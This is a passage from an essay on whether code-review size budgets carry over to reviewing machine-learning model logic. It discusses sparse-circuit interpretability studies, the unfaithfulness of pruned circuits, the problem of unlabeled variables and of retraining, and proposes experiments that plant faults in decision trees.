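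A person can follow the quotation-mark circuit about as easily as a short function. It has 12 parts and 9 connections. One part detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later step finds the earlier mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

The team spent roughly a researcher-day on each of the three circuits it studied closely, which it chose because they looked simple. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit had 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the task used 9. The totals for the other two circuits were 283 and 100, and the team thought both would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

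Reading a circuit let the team predict a failure. The circuit that counts how deeply a list is nested averages over all the text so far, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close the list wrongly. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the team understood something real about the model.

Later results make the small sizes harder to interpret. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested circuits for 16 story prompts and found that circuits of 20 neurons reproduced the network's confidence in its next word almost exactly on average. Removing those neurons typically cut the confidence to about an eighth of its original value, but for some prompts much of it survived because other parts of the network could do the same job. A reviewer who had read only the circuit would have missed those other parts.

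*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment and also found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori then used the pruning method to search for a circuit that does an absurd task, completing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The method found one with about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. A normal pronoun task needed only about 10 parts, so the absurd task's circuit was harder to find, but a method that can find it might also produce a neat explanation of something the model doesn't do.

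In another test, the pruning runs used only sentences about one man and one woman. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when the two people were the same sex, although the full model got 81% of those sentences right. Drori removed parts of the model by setting them to zero. Gao and colleagues instead held them at their average value, which Drori thinks may be more faithful. Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising.

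### What model logic shares with code

The evidence that findings about code also apply to models is strongest for tasks where a person has to follow one decision. In both studies that measured path length, people took longer to follow longer paths, as they do with extra branches in code. Piltaver and colleagues also found that people took longer to check negated statements and made more mistakes on them, as professional developers did when reading negated conditions.

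Dependence on earlier values probably makes models harder to follow, as it does code. Each layer of a neural network needs the results of the one before, like the lines of a function that reuses its variables. In Slack and colleagues' experiment, people did worst on neural networks, but these also required the most arithmetic, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. Jumping between parts made the task harder in the alien experiment.

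Nesting transfers less clearly from code to models. A tree consists entirely of nested conditions, yet people followed trees better than either of the other models. Each level of the nested tree tests one thing and rules out half the remaining predictions. In an earlier experiment, developers who read number ranges also found nested conditions easier than one long condition, so nesting may be a poor warning sign in both code and models when each level tests something simple.

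All of this evidence is about understanding what a model does. A reviewer also has to decide whether the model is right, and none of the human studies above tested whether people could find a fault planted in the logic.

### Where the comparison fails

Numbers carry much of the meaning in a model, and code metrics ignore them. *Scheduling That Speaks* describes a learned program that picks the rule for choosing which job to run next. One condition in this 2026 program is:

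```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
```

The letters stand for five measurements of the current workload, such as AO for the number of operations ready to start. As a one-line `if`, the condition adds one point to cyclomatic complexity. If all five measurements equal 0.5, the sum is 0.235 and the program uses the rule. Changing one digit, from 1.84 to 2.84, lowers the sum to −0.265, so the program no longer uses the rule, but every complexity score stays the same. A reviewer has no obvious way to tell which figure is right, whereas the cap of 10 on library fines came from a decision that somebody can look up.

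A model's logic is also hard to read when its variables have no clear meaning. In Qian, Guo and Zhao's *ReShap* (2026), a neural network condenses video-game images into 16 numbers, and a decision tree then uses those numbers to imitate the original player. A test in such a tree may check whether the ninth number is above some value, which means nothing until somebody works out what that number measures. The same problem applies to simpler models. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) argues that a clear tree is not enough and treats variables with intuitive meaning as a separate requirement.

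Researchers can supply labels, but they may be wrong. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked a language model to describe when each weight in a network matters. They counted a description as successful if it identified the text where removing the weight changed the network's predictions.

| Network | Weights whose description worked on the text it came from | Weights whose description held up reliably on new text |
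|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 37% | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 21% | 10% |
| Ordinary, trained on stories | 13% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on varied text | 12% | 0.4% |

These percentages exclude zero weights, which need no explanation. Even in the sparse networks, more than half of the descriptions that seemed right at first failed the stricter test. A reviewer who doubts a function's name can read its body, but checking the label on a learned feature takes new data and an experiment.

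Nobody designed the model's logic, either. A programmer who connects two functions usually had a reason and can explain it. An article on Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for research on the inner workings of language models, describes large weights that link parts of a network that never interact on real text. Someone reading the weights would look for a purpose that these connections don't have. Code written by AI agents has a milder form of this problem, because somebody asked for the code.

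A readable version may also differ from the model that runs. Reading the seven-test tree is like reading code if the library uses the tree itself to make predictions. But if the tree only imitates a neural network, a reviewer can approve every line and still know little about the cases where the two disagree. Some simplification methods also hide the structure a reviewer would want to see. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small network whose true logic the researchers knew. The standard tool in that experiment turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps, which gave the same answers in a different way.

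### Retraining and the size of a change

Most code review starts from the changes between two versions. When the library retrains its model on another month of loans, the tree may start with a different question, and every line of it may then change. If so, the reviewer has to read the whole model again instead of checking a small edit.

Even for small edits, the size of an edit is a poor guide to how many predictions it affects. In either version of the example, replacing test g affects only predictions 7 and 8, while replacing test a affects all eight, though each edit changes one line. Two people can also extract different logic from the same network. In Drori's results, pruning runs that differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data produced circuits that behaved differently on new sentences.

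There are ways around this for small models. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes tree programs that people can edit by hand, and a change to one of them could go through ordinary review. The library could also keep the questions fixed and let retraining adjust only the thresholds, so that the reviewer compares seven old numbers with seven new ones. Or it could run the old and new models on the same past loans and have someone look only at the loans whose predictions changed. This check works for a model of any size because nobody has to read the logic, but it covers only the kinds of loan in the sample.

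### Budgets to test on model logic

Two kinds of size budget could plausibly carry over from code. Both are still hypotheses, because the studies above measured how well people follow logic, not how well they find faults in it.

| Budget | Hypothesis for model logic | Evidence so far | Study that would set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per unit, for one case | Limit the number of tests on the longest path | Longer paths took longer; paths of up to seven tests were manageable for trained readers | Plant faults at different depths and count how many people find them |
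| Per unit, for the whole model | Limit the number of outcomes, and count weights separately from tests | Ratings of difficulty tracked the number of outcomes in 11 small trees | Hold path length fixed and vary the number of outcomes well beyond 11 |
| Per sitting | Limit the outcomes, rules or weights that one person checks at a time | None from models | Compare faults found early and late in a session |

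The tree study may already contain some evidence on how the length of a sitting affects people's answers. People spent about 55 minutes on it in all, and the researchers varied the order of the questions within each task so that practice would not favour any question. This would also let them compare answers to the same question when it came early and when it came late.

The most useful experiment would copy the design of the one in which developers reviewed changes with planted defects. One group of librarians would check a tree with 8 outcomes, and another would check one with 64. Both trees would contain the same fault, such as a threshold of 30 days where the library's records support 3. If each person had one fault to find, the new experiment would need about 67 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the one in the review experiment (from 59% to 35%).

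The participants should know the subject, because people who know nothing about lending can follow a tree perfectly without noticing that a threshold is absurd. Slack et al. and Lage et al. deliberately kept such knowledge out of their studies to isolate the effect of the model's form. The study could also give some people a diagram and others the same logic as code, with correct labels for half of each group and one misleading label for the rest. To test retraining, it could show people an old and a new version of the model and ask which cases the new one treats differently.

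It is too early to apply either budget to circuits extracted from neural networks. The clearest circuit has nine connections and took about a day of a specialist's time, and pruning can still produce a circuit that misdescribes the network. Researchers need a reliable test of whether a circuit matches its model before they run experiments on how many connections a person can check.
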